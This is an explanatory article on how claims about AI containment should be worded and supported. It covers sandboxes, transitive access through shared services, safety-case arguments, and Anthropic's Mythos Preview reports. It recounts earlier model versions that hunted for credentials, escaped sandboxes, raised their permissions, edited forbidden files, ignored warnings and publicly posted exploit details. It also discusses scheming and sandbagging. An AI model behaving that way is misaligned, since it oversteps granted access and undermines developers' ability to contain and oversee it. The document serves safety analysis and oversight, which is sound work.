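# "Does not have access" and "cannot get access" in claims about AI containment

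## What it means to say an agent cannot reach something

AI containment is the practice of limiting what an AI system can reach and change while it works. Developers describe these limits in the reports they publish with their models, often in a short statement such as "the agent has no internet access". This can mean that nobody has given the agent a connection, or that the agent could not get one however hard it tried, which is a much stronger claim. Computer scientists have studied the difference since the 1970s. It became a practical matter for AI developers in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed an escape from a test environment. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a think-tank primer, opens with that escape.

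### Agents and where they run

A chatbot produces text, whereas an agent also acts on a computer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model picks an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit on steps.

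Nobody can list in advance everything an agent will request, because the model chooses its actions as it works. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, treat this as a break with sixty years of access control, the practice of deciding which users and programs may do what on a computer. Designers of earlier systems could assume that trusted code fixed the set of requests. For example, an agent asked to draft a report from company records may do the work locally or send the records to an outside analysis service, and the person who set the task may never learn that there was a choice.

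Developers therefore often run agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to isolate the code an agent runs. Pirch and colleagues want a sandbox to limit which files a component can see, how it uses the network, and which environment variables and credentials it holds. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof that its holder may do something. The system usually cannot determine how the holder got it. An environment variable is a named value that a running program receives from its surroundings. Programmers often pass keys to software this way, so code that can read the variables can read the keys.

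Few sandboxes are completely sealed, since an agent needs materials to work with. Many let the agent use a shared service, a system that several agents or workloads may use. A common one is an internal store of software packages, the ready-made code that programmers download instead of writing. *Access Control and Authorization*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, includes the old advice to minimize such shared mechanisms, because each one is a common target that all its users can attack.

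### Five readings of one sentence

"The agent has no internet access" has at least five readings, and different facts make each of them true.

- Nobody granted access. The agent's permissions do not include the internet. This is a fact about someone's decision, and reading the settings will usually confirm it.
- No connection exists. No route leads from the place where the agent runs to the internet, whatever anyone has permitted.
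- Nobody has seen the agent reach the internet. This is a fact about records, and it can be no better than the records are.
- The agent tried and failed. This covers the attempts that took place, by the routes the agent took, with the effort it spent.
- The agent could not obtain access, under stated assumptions. This covers attempts that nobody has made, including attempts by routes that nobody has thought of.

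In ordinary speech, it is easy to confuse a missing permission with a missing connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "access" and "permissions" as separate features of an AI system's operating environment. Access covers the resources and channels through which the system can affect the world, and permissions are its authorisations to take specific actions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives an example of having one without the other. An agent may be able to open and read a social media site but lack permission to publish there, or it may have permission to publish but be unable to load the site.

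If an agent could not get internet access during some period, then it did not reach the internet in that period and any attempt it made failed. The reverse does not follow, because an agent that did not reach the internet may never have tried, and one that tried and failed might succeed on a second attempt. The absence of a connection comes closest to supporting "could not", but only if the search for connections covered every indirect route and the agent cannot create a new one.

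### What an agent has and what it could get

Present access is what an agent can reach now with its existing permissions, connections and credentials. Acquirable access is what it could come to reach from there by its own actions. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, draws a similar distinction for abilities. A system's contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the resources at hand. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with resources it could eventually make available to itself. The paper's example is a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. It can find a calculator, so the addition is within its reachable capabilities but not its contextual ones.

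An agent can gain access in steps. Let A₀ be everything the agent can reach now, A₁ everything it could reach after one further gain, such as finding a password, A₂ everything it could reach after a second gain, and so on. "The agent does not have access to X" means that X is outside A₀, while "the agent cannot get access to X" means that X is outside every set in the series. Inspecting the agent's present access is enough to check the first claim, but checking the second requires an argument about events that have not happened.

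Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, describe the same asymmetry with two computer users, Alice and Bob. Whether Bob has permission to read a file now depends only on current permissions, but whether he eventually gains permission also depends on who or what might pass it to him and how they behave. Miller and Shapiro argue that nobody can predict in general whether he will gain it, though a cautious calculation can return either a reliable "no" or a "maybe".

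An agent's present access can grow in three ways. It can find a credential, for example in a file or an environment variable that someone forgot to clear, and use it on any system that accepts it. It can gain a higher level of permission on a system than anyone granted it, which security engineers call privilege escalation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* points out that an agent that manages cloud accounts and credentials as part of its job is already well placed to do this. Finally, the agent can use a service that has wider access than it does.

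Growth through a service is the easiest to overlook because the agent may not break any rules. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which governs what a program may do to things it can touch directly, from authority, which includes every effect it can bring about, even through other programs. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read it but not permission. Alan Karp gave an everyday example in a reply to Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, a mailing-list thread about these two words. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a home page, but anyone who requests the page from the server can see the file's contents. Access gained through something else in this way is transitive access, and an inventory of the agent's own permissions will not include it.

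### A package service

Suppose an agent writes software in a sandbox, and its only connection outside the sandbox is to a package service, from which it may request packages by name. The service is connected to the internet so that it can fetch packages it does not yet hold. Anyone with access to the service's administrator account can change where the service connects. The sandbox's documentation includes the sentence "the agent has no internet access".

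The statement that the agent does not have access to the internet is true if "access" means permission, because nobody granted it. If "access" means a connection, the answer depends on whether indirect connections count. The sandbox has no direct link to the internet, but it is connected to a service that is connected to the internet, so there is an unbroken path between them.

Suppose that a month of logs shows only package requests. The agent has still been causing internet traffic all month, because whenever it asks for a package that the service lacks, the service downloads it from the internet. The agent therefore has a little authority over the internet, though it has no permission to use it. The writer of the documentation presumably had something larger in mind, such as sending data to an address of the agent's choosing, but the sentence does not specify it. The logs settle that larger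 question only if a misused package request would have looked different from a normal one.

Suppose also that a tester told the agent to load a public web page, and the sandbox blocked the agent's attempt. The sentence is true of that attempt, but the agent tried to connect directly, without involving the service.

The remaining reading is that the agent could not obtain access. An agent that found the administrator's password could point the service wherever it liked, and so could one that found a flaw in the service that lets an ordinary user act as the administrator. Whether either is possible depends on where the administrator keeps the password and how sound the service's code is. The description covers neither, so the answer is Miller and Shapiro's "maybe".

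*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gives a rule that fits this arrangement, although it was written about data leaks. If a confined program, one that runs under restrictions, calls another program that is not trusted, the second program must be confined too. The package service in the example runs outside the sandbox and has its own connection. Anyone who claims that the agent could not get online is therefore also claiming that the package service can be trusted, and the documentation does not mention that service.

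### What a "cannot" claim has to specify

A claim that an agent cannot reach something must define "reach", as the package downloads show. It must also specify five other things.

- Which agent, or which group of agents. A more capable model may find what its predecessor missed in the same sandbox. Limits on single agents also fail to add up to a limit on the group: as Wei and Xiong observe, two agents with permission for one purchase each will buy two things. In the package example, one agent might come upon the password and leave it where another can read it.
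- What access they start from. This means the permissions, the credentials (including those in environment variables) and every service within reach. If an engineer connects one more service, the old claim no longer covers the new arrangement.
- Over what time. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) contrasts "Jian can hit a homerun" with "Jian can hit a homerun on the next pitch". Denying the second commits a speaker to very little, and denying the first commits them to a great deal. "Cannot reach the internet" can likewise cover a one-hour run or the life of the system. A long period also gives the surroundings time to change. Karp points out in Nicol's thread that authority over a service's effects changes when the service changes its behaviour, even if permission to call it stays the same.
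- With how much effort. *The Loss of Control Playbook* defines capabilities as what a system can do when people have drawn out its best performance and given it enough resources, and warns that this may differ greatly from what it does under realistic conditions. One casual attempt and ten thousand determined ones test different claims.
- Assuming what about the software. A sandbox protects only if it controls every relevant effect, as Pirch and colleagues stress. Most claims also rest on the belief that the sandbox and the services around it contain no flaw that the agent could find and use.

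For the package service, a complete claim might read: "For the next seven days, no agent running model M in this sandbox, and no group of up to twenty such agents, can send data to an internet address it chooses. Each agent starts without credentials but with permission to request packages by name, and it may use up to a thousand hours of computing. We assume that the service's login check has no flaw and that the administrator's password appears nowhere an agent can read." This is clumsier than "the agent has no internet access", but a critic can test each part, and if the claim fails, people can find out which part was wrong.

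### "Cannot" and "will not"

An agent may also stay off the internet because it does not try to reach it. How often a model attempts something is its propensity, which is separate from whether an attempt would succeed. The agent in the package example might have found the password on its first day and never used it, and its record would look the same as that of an agent that had no way to reach the internet.

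An agent that cannot reach something is easiest to confuse with one that will not when a developer relies on instructions or training. Instructing an agent not to use the internet does not block its access. Pirch and colleagues note that such instructions affect the agent's behaviour only through the language model, so text that the model reads later can override them. Sources disagree about how to classify refusals learned in training. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims made in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It classes refusal behaviour as a limit on capability, alongside design limits such as a disabled network. Sharkey and colleagues class it as propensity, because people can talk a model out of its refusals and so reveal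 that it had the ability all along. Their classification is better for claims about access, because a model that declines to use a password it has found still has the password.

There is an exact version of the distinction in the theory of programming languages. Koepe (2019), in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, sets out definitions by Drossopoulou and colleagues for an object *o*, meaning one component of a program *P*, when the program is in state σ. The current permission CP(σ, *o*) is the set of objects that *o* can call directly now. The eventual permission EP(*P*, σ, *o*) gathers what *o* can call directly in any state to which *P* can lead. The maximal permission MP(σ, *o*) does the same for every state to which any program at all could lead under the rules of the language. Each set contains the one before:

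CP(σ, *o*) ⊆ EP(*P*, σ, *o*) ⊆ MP(σ, *o*)

*o* will not come to call anything outside its eventual permission, given how *P* behaves, and cannot come to call anything outside its maximal permission, given the rules. With conventional software, an engineer can read *P* and work out the eventual permission. An agent makes up its requests as it goes, so there is no complete *P* to read, and a developer who wants to write "cannot" has to argue from the maximal permission, as if the agent might try anything the rules allow. Even this argument works only if the rules hold, which in a real system means that the software enforcing them has no exploitable flaw.

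## How safety cases word and support claims about access

A developer would normally argue that an agent cannot reach something in a safety case. Nuclear, aviation and railway companies have written safety cases for years, and AI developers have recently begun to adopt them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence that the arguments are true, and the scope in which the case holds. Scope matters a great deal for claims about access, because an agent that cannot reach the internet from one network may be able to reach it from another.

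### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many AI safety cases use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a test result or a record of the system's settings. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition breaks a claim into smaller claims that together cover it. For example, a developer might argue that a sandbox has no route to the internet by going through its network links one at a time. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing. For example, a developer might argue that a system is bad at finding security flaws in real software because it did badly on a set of exercises. Both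 kinds of argument need a side-claim, the assumption that makes the step work. In the first example, the side-claim is that the list of links is complete, and in the second, it is that the exercises resemble the real task. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

Goemans and colleagues observe that claims near the top of a safety case tend to be vague and impossible to prove directly, while those near the bottom are specific enough to check. Their example of a top claim is that a system "cannot uplift cyberattackers", meaning make them more capable. Their example of a bottom claim is that the system did not score above a certain baseline on a certain set of tasks. The arguments between the two are meant to justify inferring "cannot" from "did not", and someone who reads only the top claim will not know how good those arguments are.

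### What an access-limited claim rests on

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and built a taxonomy of the claims, arguments and evidence in safety cases. One group consists of claims that a system is safe because its capabilities are limited. It includes control-based claims, which depend on design choices outside the model, and intrinsic claims, which depend on properties of the model itself. An "access-limited" claim is a control-based claim that a system cannot access unauthorised networks, data repositories or sensitive resources. Lee and colleagues give the example "System X cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints."

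The sample claim does not quite match the definition, because it is about what is external rather than what is unauthorised. If a company authorises System X to query a supplier's database, System X can satisfy the definition even though the sample claim is false.

A larger problem is the word "cannot", which appears in five of the six sample sentences for capability-limited claims, on both sides of the divide. Sentences with this same form can become false for different reasons. The claim about internet endpoints becomes false as soon as an engineer moves System X from its sandbox to an ordinary office computer, even though the model is the same. The intrinsic claim that System X "cannot retrieve or deduce information outside the approved knowledge base" could become false if a more capable model ran in the same sandbox with the same controls.

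The difference is much clearer in the arguments Lee and colleagues attach to these claims. In their sample control argument, the system is capable of serious harm, but restrictions prevent it from using those capabilities, nobody will modify it to get around the restrictions, and nobody will steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In their sample intrinsic argument, the system could not cause serious harm however anyone modified or used it. This is an inability argument, the part of a safety case used to show that a model lacks the capability to cause a given harm. It needs evidence about the model, whereas the control argument also needs evidence about the restrictions.

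Lee and colleagues also give an example of deduction: a system with no external network access cannot exfiltrate sensitive data (send it out without permission). This infers what access a system could get from what it has now, an inference that fails for the package service described earlier. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that deduction requires stable premises, and few premises about a network stay stable when engineers keep changing it.

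Their review found few safety cases that would detect such a change. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring and governance after deployment, and many did not specify how independent, complete or recent their evidence was.

### Inability arguments and their history

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) explains the difference between inability and control with the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability) or because the robber is in jail (control). It may also be safe because the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference). An access-limited claim is a control claim, like the claim that the robber is in jail.

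An inability argument, in their account, has to hold in any setting the system could realistically be in, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists ways an unrestricted system could cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which any system able to carry out one of those plans could also complete. The developers train the system on demonstrations of the tasks and check that it still fails them. If the argument succeeds, nobody needs to know much about the system's access, because the system would be unable to cause a catastrophe with any access it could realistically get.

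Clymer and colleagues considered this kind of argument practical and potentially strong, but expected it to work less well as systems became more capable. A system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a major economy could probably also earn money and copy itself across the internet, which is one of the abilities the argument has to rule out. They predicted that developers would move from arguments based on inability to arguments based on control, and later on trustworthiness.

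A developer who relies on a control such as a sandbox still needs an inability argument, but a narrower one, that the system cannot escape the sandbox or do harm through the channels left open. Clymer and colleagues divide the argument from isolation into two parts. The environment must leave the system only a few intended channels, and the system must be incapable of causing an unacceptable outcome through them. Control arguments in general also have to show that the system cannot evade its restrictions, which they would test with proxy tasks too.

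Later in 2024, Goemans and colleagues developed a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. They defined inability as not being capable of something "even absent any safeguards", and noted that developers were largely relying on such arguments, often without spelling them out. The template starts from the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then identifies the easiest ways it could do damage. One is to help a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The model's ability is tested with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The template also requires evidence that the testers drew out the model's best performance and that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, which Goemans and colleagues thought current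 models very unlikely to be capable of. They focused on people using AI to attack others and left systems that act on their own for later research, so the template does not directly address an agent that tries to leave its sandbox.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about a form of autonomous action called scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances and of how people oversee it. It then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

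Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining this argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment. They also disputed that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Nobody had hidden anything, and the reviewers attributed the harm to access to a privileged channel and the failure of ordinary controls. This is a serious objection to leaving access out of a safety case, because a system of modest ability could do great damage from a powerful enough position. The reviewers added that developers are actively trying to build many of the abilities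 whose absence the argument depends on.

By August 2026 some of the same researchers had gone further. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) concluded that inability arguments would probably no longer be viable for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and situational awareness of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. This judgement is based on one incident, but it fits the prediction Clymer and colleagues made two years earlier. It does not rule out inability arguments about weaker models, or about harms that remain far beyond any model's abilities.

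### The case of the Gemini 2.5 coding agent

The same August 2026 paper contains a worked safety case for a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The case belongs to RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people, not to Google DeepMind. Barrett and colleagues invented the company to try out a method of checking whether decision-makers understand what they approve. RobotCorp reuses Google DeepMind's scheming argument as one component of its case, much as a carmaker might reuse a supplier's safety documents.

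RobotCorp's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, meaning a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The safety case allots a quarter of this limit, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. Where scheming could work through the robots' software, the case offers three "legs" of support: the agent lacks the ability to scheme, physical limits on the robot prevent harm even if the code is bad, and checks catch harmful code before it enters the product.

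Barrett and colleagues expect to remove the inability argument from any future version. Google DeepMind's argument covered use inside Google and a level of harm that the earlier reviewers had taken to mean losses above $1 billion. Eleven of the eighteen unresolved defeaters in RobotCorp's table concern inability. Barrett and colleagues also note that Google DeepMind had assumed its own oversight of the model would be in place, so its "inability" case was arguably a control case. RobotCorp would receive the model without that oversight.

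Without this leg, the safety case depends more on claims about access, some of which are easy to miss. The evaluation of the code checks assumes an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and can read the entire codebase, but cannot write to the environment where the checks run. If that last assumption is wrong, a good detection rate in tests would be little evidence of safety, because the agent could tamper with the checks.

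Another claim is that the agent's permissions exclude the safety case and the review process, and that RobotCorp enforces and monitors this exclusion. The paper records a defeater against this claim, which is that the exclusion is currently a policy rather than a mechanism, so forbidden use might go unnoticed. The paper also adopts a general rule that where a company withholds access only by policy, it must add an enforced condition, and the enforcement becomes a claim that needs its own evidence. This rule would improve the taxonomy's sample claim, which doesn't indicate whether the restriction is enforced.

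RobotCorp's claim about the code checks applies to a particular model version, scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) and permission set. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not merge it until RobotCorp has repeated the checks. This is a good safeguard, but it leaves one gap in controlling access, because a shared service can gain a new internet connection while the model, scaffold and permission set stay the same.

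The case is a sketch. Barrett and colleagues marked most of the evidence for the new controls "to be gathered" and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on it. The case is a useful example of how to word and arrange claims about access, but it contains no evidence that any such claim is true.

### The sample claim, rewritten

"System X cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints" could become either of two more exact claims. The first is about present access:

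"As configured on 1 March, System X has no permission, credential or network route that lets it connect to a database outside the company or to an internet address, directly or through a service that passes on its requests."

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| System X's permissions allow no such connection. | Settings on the running system | The inspector read a design document, and the running system differs from it. |
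| No network route leads from the sandbox to an outside address. | A map of routes and attempts to connect from inside | The attempts covered only some kinds of connection. |
| No credential given to System X opens an outside database. | A list of its credentials and what accepts them | One credential has wider rights than its label suggests. |
| No service that System X may use passes on its requests. | A list of services and their connections | The list omits a service, or a listed service fetches material from the internet on request. |

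The second claim is about acquirable access:

"From 1 to 31 March, System X in this configuration cannot obtain such a connection by any sequence of its own actions, using up to 1,000 hours of computing. We assume that the operating system beneath the sandbox has no exploitable flaw."

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The present-access claim stays true all month. | An initial inspection and a record of later changes | An engineer connects a new service on 10 March. |
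| System X cannot find a credential that opens a way out. | A search of everything it can read or come to read | The search misses a password in an old log, or a user pastes one into a task. |
| System X cannot raise its permissions in the sandbox or on a service. | Code review, escape tests or a formal proof | The testers overlook a flaw that System X could find, or System X does badly in the tests on purpose. |
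| System X cannot change a service so that it passes on requests. | Inspection of who may change the service's settings | An ordinary user's permissions turn out to include one of those settings. |
| System X cannot get a person or another agent to open a connection for it. | Approval rules and limits on sharing between agents | An engineer approves a plausible request. |

Both claims also need a side-claim that the rows cover every possibility. For present access, this means listing every existing connection, which is a tedious but finite task. For acquirable access, it means listing everything System X might try. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to show that their red team is "sufficiently competitive" with the system at finding ways to gain access. They think this is feasible for moderately capable systems, because the red team knows the defences, can retry its attacks and can use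 AI itself. They doubt it is feasible for systems whose work is beyond human ability.

A developer who installs a better model and changes nothing else can keep the sub-claims about what access the model has now, but has to re-examine most of the sub-claims about what access it could get.

### Short claims and their limits

Short, specific claims can be tested and shown to be wrong. RobotCorp's case originally included Google DeepMind's assumption that human oversight works as well on AI systems as on employees. Barrett and colleagues replaced this assumption because no measurement could support or refute it. The new claim gives the proportion of planted harmful changes that the checks catch. Vague terms also waste reviewers' time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that Google DeepMind's argument did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers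 had to supply a definition. They also could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included its tools and memory. An access claim with that ambiguity would be impossible to test, because an agent's tools largely determine what it can reach.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method behind both of Barrett's papers, is one attempt to impose this discipline. It restricts arguments to five types of building block, requires a plain-language explanation of why the system has its claimed properties, and records the defeaters the developer has answered.

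The main objection is that a claim people can check may replace the claim that matters. Goemans and colleagues worry that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which a system does poorly. In a sandbox, the equivalent would be an evaluator testing the direct route to the internet, finding it blocked, and never examining the package service. A developer can also make a claim true by defining the system narrowly enough to exclude the parts that would make the claim false, and Barrett and colleagues tell reviewers to look for this.

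Claims that each look sound may also fail together. RobotCorp's code checks are jointly sufficient only if no two of them can fail in the same way. In the table on acquirable access, one administrator's password might defeat the sub-claims about credentials, permissions and services at once. Numerical estimates do not solve this problem. RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000 is precise, but the paper presenting it acknowledges that the figure is not derived from anything. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical threshold because it would suggest more rigour than current methods allow.

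These are good reasons to publish the side-claims along with the short claims, but weak reasons to go back to vague claims such as "System X cannot connect", which depends on just as many assumptions as the longer version without stating them. Completeness remains the hardest part, and Goemans and colleagues call it perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. A developer who cannot defend the completeness of the second table can still publish the first claim, with its date.

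## What system cards and risk reports say models can reach

Developers make most of their public statements about access in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its tests, behaviour and safeguards. A risk report assesses at greater length how a developer's models might cause serious harm and what prevents it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a series of both between October 2025 and August 2026, including detailed accounts of failures in its own controls. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

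The most informative of these documents are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, both dated 7 April 2026. Anthropic kept the model from general release, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and offered it to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's staff had been using early versions since 24 February.

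### A missing permission

In the risk update, Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview "does not have permission to manage access controls". This is a claim that nobody granted the model this permission. Anyone able to read the relevant settings could check it, although Anthropic does not describe such a check. The restriction matters because an agent that managed access controls could grant itself other permissions. But an agent without this permission might still find an administrator's password, or get past the controls without changing them.

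Anthropic acknowledges that the model has the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions under discussion, and that Anthropic "cannot rely solely on limited affordances to rule out any of the pathways". Affordances are the actions that a model's surroundings make possible. The pathways are six routes by which a misbehaving model could make serious harm more likely later on. The word "cannot" here applies to Anthropic, which is admitting that restricted access alone is not enough to rule out these routes.

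A pathway leads to harm only if the model attempts something and the attempt succeeds, and Anthropic assesses the two separately. It believes Mythos Preview may be able to do every task the pathways require if it has enough computing time, nobody monitors it, and it can retry after failing. Anthropic's argument that attempts would fail therefore depends only on the claim that the model is bad at acting secretly and getting things right the first time. One piece of evidence is SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, up from about 0% for previous models.

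### What earlier versions reached

The incidents in the system card show that a model may be able to reach resources it has no permission to use. Anthropic reports that earlier versions of Mythos Preview searched data about running programs for credentials and tried to get around their sandboxes and raise their own permissions. In several cases they reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including credentials for messaging services, source-code storage, and Anthropic's API. They also edited files that they had no permission to edit. Some of these attempts came after the software around the model had explicitly warned it not to bypass an obstacle.

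In one case, a model tried to change the outside address that a running service sent its data to. An agent could misuse the package service described earlier in the same way.

An accurate list of what staff had given the model would have omitted the messaging and source-code credentials. The model did not yet have them but could acquire them, and each one could have led to more access.

Automated monitoring of internal use detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual responses from the model). These attempts were most common when the model lacked access that its task required. For example, it sometimes searched for Slack or GitHub credentials when it had none. The detected attempts were never subtle and often failed.

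Records from training are more useful, because they include both attempts and successes. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training, in which it practises tasks in restricted environments. The model tried to get past network restrictions to reach the internet in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, so roughly one attempt in five worked. The other 99.99% of episodes passed without unauthorised internet access mainly because the model seldom tried to get it, so that figure alone doesn't show that the restrictions were strong.

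In every case Anthropic observed, the model used its internet access only to complete the assigned task, for instance by downloading data that gave it a shortcut. That is reassuring about the model's aims, but the restrictions still failed. Anthropic also found that instructing models to avoid this kind of behaviour did not always work.

### The instructed sandbox escape

Anthropic also gave an earlier version of Mythos Preview a secured sandbox computer and had a simulated user tell it to escape and send a message to the researcher running the test. Anthropic meant the sandbox to reach "only a small number of predetermined services", but the model gained broad access to the internet. The researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its exploit on several public but hard-to-find websites.

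The model was following an instruction when it escaped, so the escape is weak evidence about what it would try on its own. But one success is enough to disprove the claim that it could not get online from there. Anthropic reports that the model used the same technique to get unauthorised internet access during training, so it sometimes tried this without being asked to escape.

To limit what readers might conclude, Anthropic added a footnote saying that the sandbox was "separate from the system that was running the model itself". That system also held the model's weights and had much stronger protection. The model did not demonstrate an ability to access its weights or to reach any internal systems or services.

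This information is useful but limited. The model's task was to escape the sandbox and send a message, and Anthropic does not report that the model tried to access its own weights or internal systems. "Did not demonstrate" therefore means only that nobody saw such access in one test, not that the model tried and failed. The two "separate" systems were also connected, since the model had to send instructions to the sandbox and receive results. The footnote's claim depends on that channel carrying nothing else.

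### Claims about the final version

All the severe incidents of this kind involved earlier versions. Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response, adding practice environments that penalised it for expanding its permissions without authorisation and for using destructive workarounds. Anthropic writes of the final version that "we have not seen it show the same kinds of severe misbehavior", but that the tendencies do not appear to be completely absent. The final version still took reckless shortcuts in lower-stakes settings, and it very occasionally shared confidential information through web pages that outsiders could open.

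The sentence about severe misbehaviour is based on what people have and have not seen in staff reports, monitoring of real use and 2,300 simulated sessions in which another model probes the one under study. This evidence is a reasonable basis for believing that the final version misbehaves less often. It is weaker evidence about severe and rare behaviour, because similar tests had missed such behaviour before.

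Before the first internal release, Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours of testing. The early version refused to steal model weights or the company's root cryptographic keys, even under pressure, and testers recommended going ahead with the release. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use by staff. Anthropic says this is because testers find it hard to simulate very long sessions on networked computers, and because rare behaviour shows up only in a large number of transcripts. It has since improved its tests, but says that evaluating a model in such settings remains difficult.

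Even if training succeeded completely, the model could still reach the credentials that earlier versions found, unless someone had moved them or blocked access to them.

One result in the system card comes closer to a claim about ability, because the model tried to escape a sandbox and failed under stated conditions. External testers found that an early version was very good at escaping from sandboxes with known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes, but it found no new exploits in a harder test against a correctly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. The testers treated their results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The result also applies only to correctly configured sandboxes, and Anthropic does not claim that all of its own are correctly configured.

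### Model weights and sandboxes

In the risk update, Anthropic says its weight security programme is meant to protect against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The programme explicitly excludes state attackers with advanced capabilities and "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It is less clear where Claude models fit. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview occasionally receives "relatively sensitive internal access". An agent with access to systems that process weights would be in much the same position as the excluded insiders.

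Anthropic then lists ten controls. Several are better suited to stopping an outsider than an agent already working inside the company. For example, sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. Anthropic says this is meant to make stolen credentials useless on an attacker's own computers, but an agent in an approved location would pass the check. Limits on which software can run on employees' devices also do little to stop an agent that runs elsewhere.

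Other controls would hinder an agent. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, network limits slow large transfers, and cloud storage rules prevent anyone from writing weights to locations outside the company's security perimeter. Anthropic writes that the transfer limits make theft slower and easier to detect, which is a fair description, and does not claim that they make it impossible. The list is evidence that the controls exist, but it includes no test in which Mythos Preview tried to get past them.

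In the section on sandboxes, Anthropic writes that the model's actions during training and evaluation run in sandboxes that "are not supposed to be granted generic cluster access", meaning general use of Anthropic's large groups of computers. "Not supposed to" describes an intention, and Anthropic acknowledges that its sandboxes may sometimes be misconfigured in ways that would let an attacker as competent as Mythos Preview escape.

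Anthropic increasingly uses Mythos Preview itself to find such mistakes. On this basis, Anthropic expects the model to be "somewhat likely to fail to break out of sandboxes", unless the model consistently hides flaws when looking for them. Because the model is inspecting sandboxes meant to contain it, the evidence depends on the assumption that it reports what it finds.

For internal work outside training, Anthropic runs its most autonomous agents either in some form of sandbox or with a classifier, a program that judges actions and can block them. Anthropic had not evaluated either safeguard against its six pathways and thought Mythos Preview could probably bypass at least one of the two safeguards. Anthropic also runs automatic tests on its infrastructure, for example to check that two machines cannot exchange traffic if they are not supposed to. These tests can support a claim that no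 connection exists, but only for the pairs of machines tested.

### Self-exfiltration and rogue deployment

Two of the six pathways concern what a model can reach. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights, or another model's, to an outside server, where the copy runs beyond the developer's control. In a rogue internal deployment, a model sets up a copy of itself on the developer's systems with fewer safeguards and no monitoring. It could do this with its own set of chips or with specially privileged access to an existing copy.

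For each pathway, Anthropic lists the factors that reduce risk and rates their strength. Against self-exfiltration, it rates weight security, sandboxes, blocking and after-the-fact monitoring together as one weak factor that makes an attempt "somewhat unlikely to succeed". Monitoring of internal use is another weak factor. The moderate factors are that the model probably would not try, and that an escaped copy could probably do only limited damage. Keeping such a copy running undetected would be near or beyond the limit of the model's abilities.

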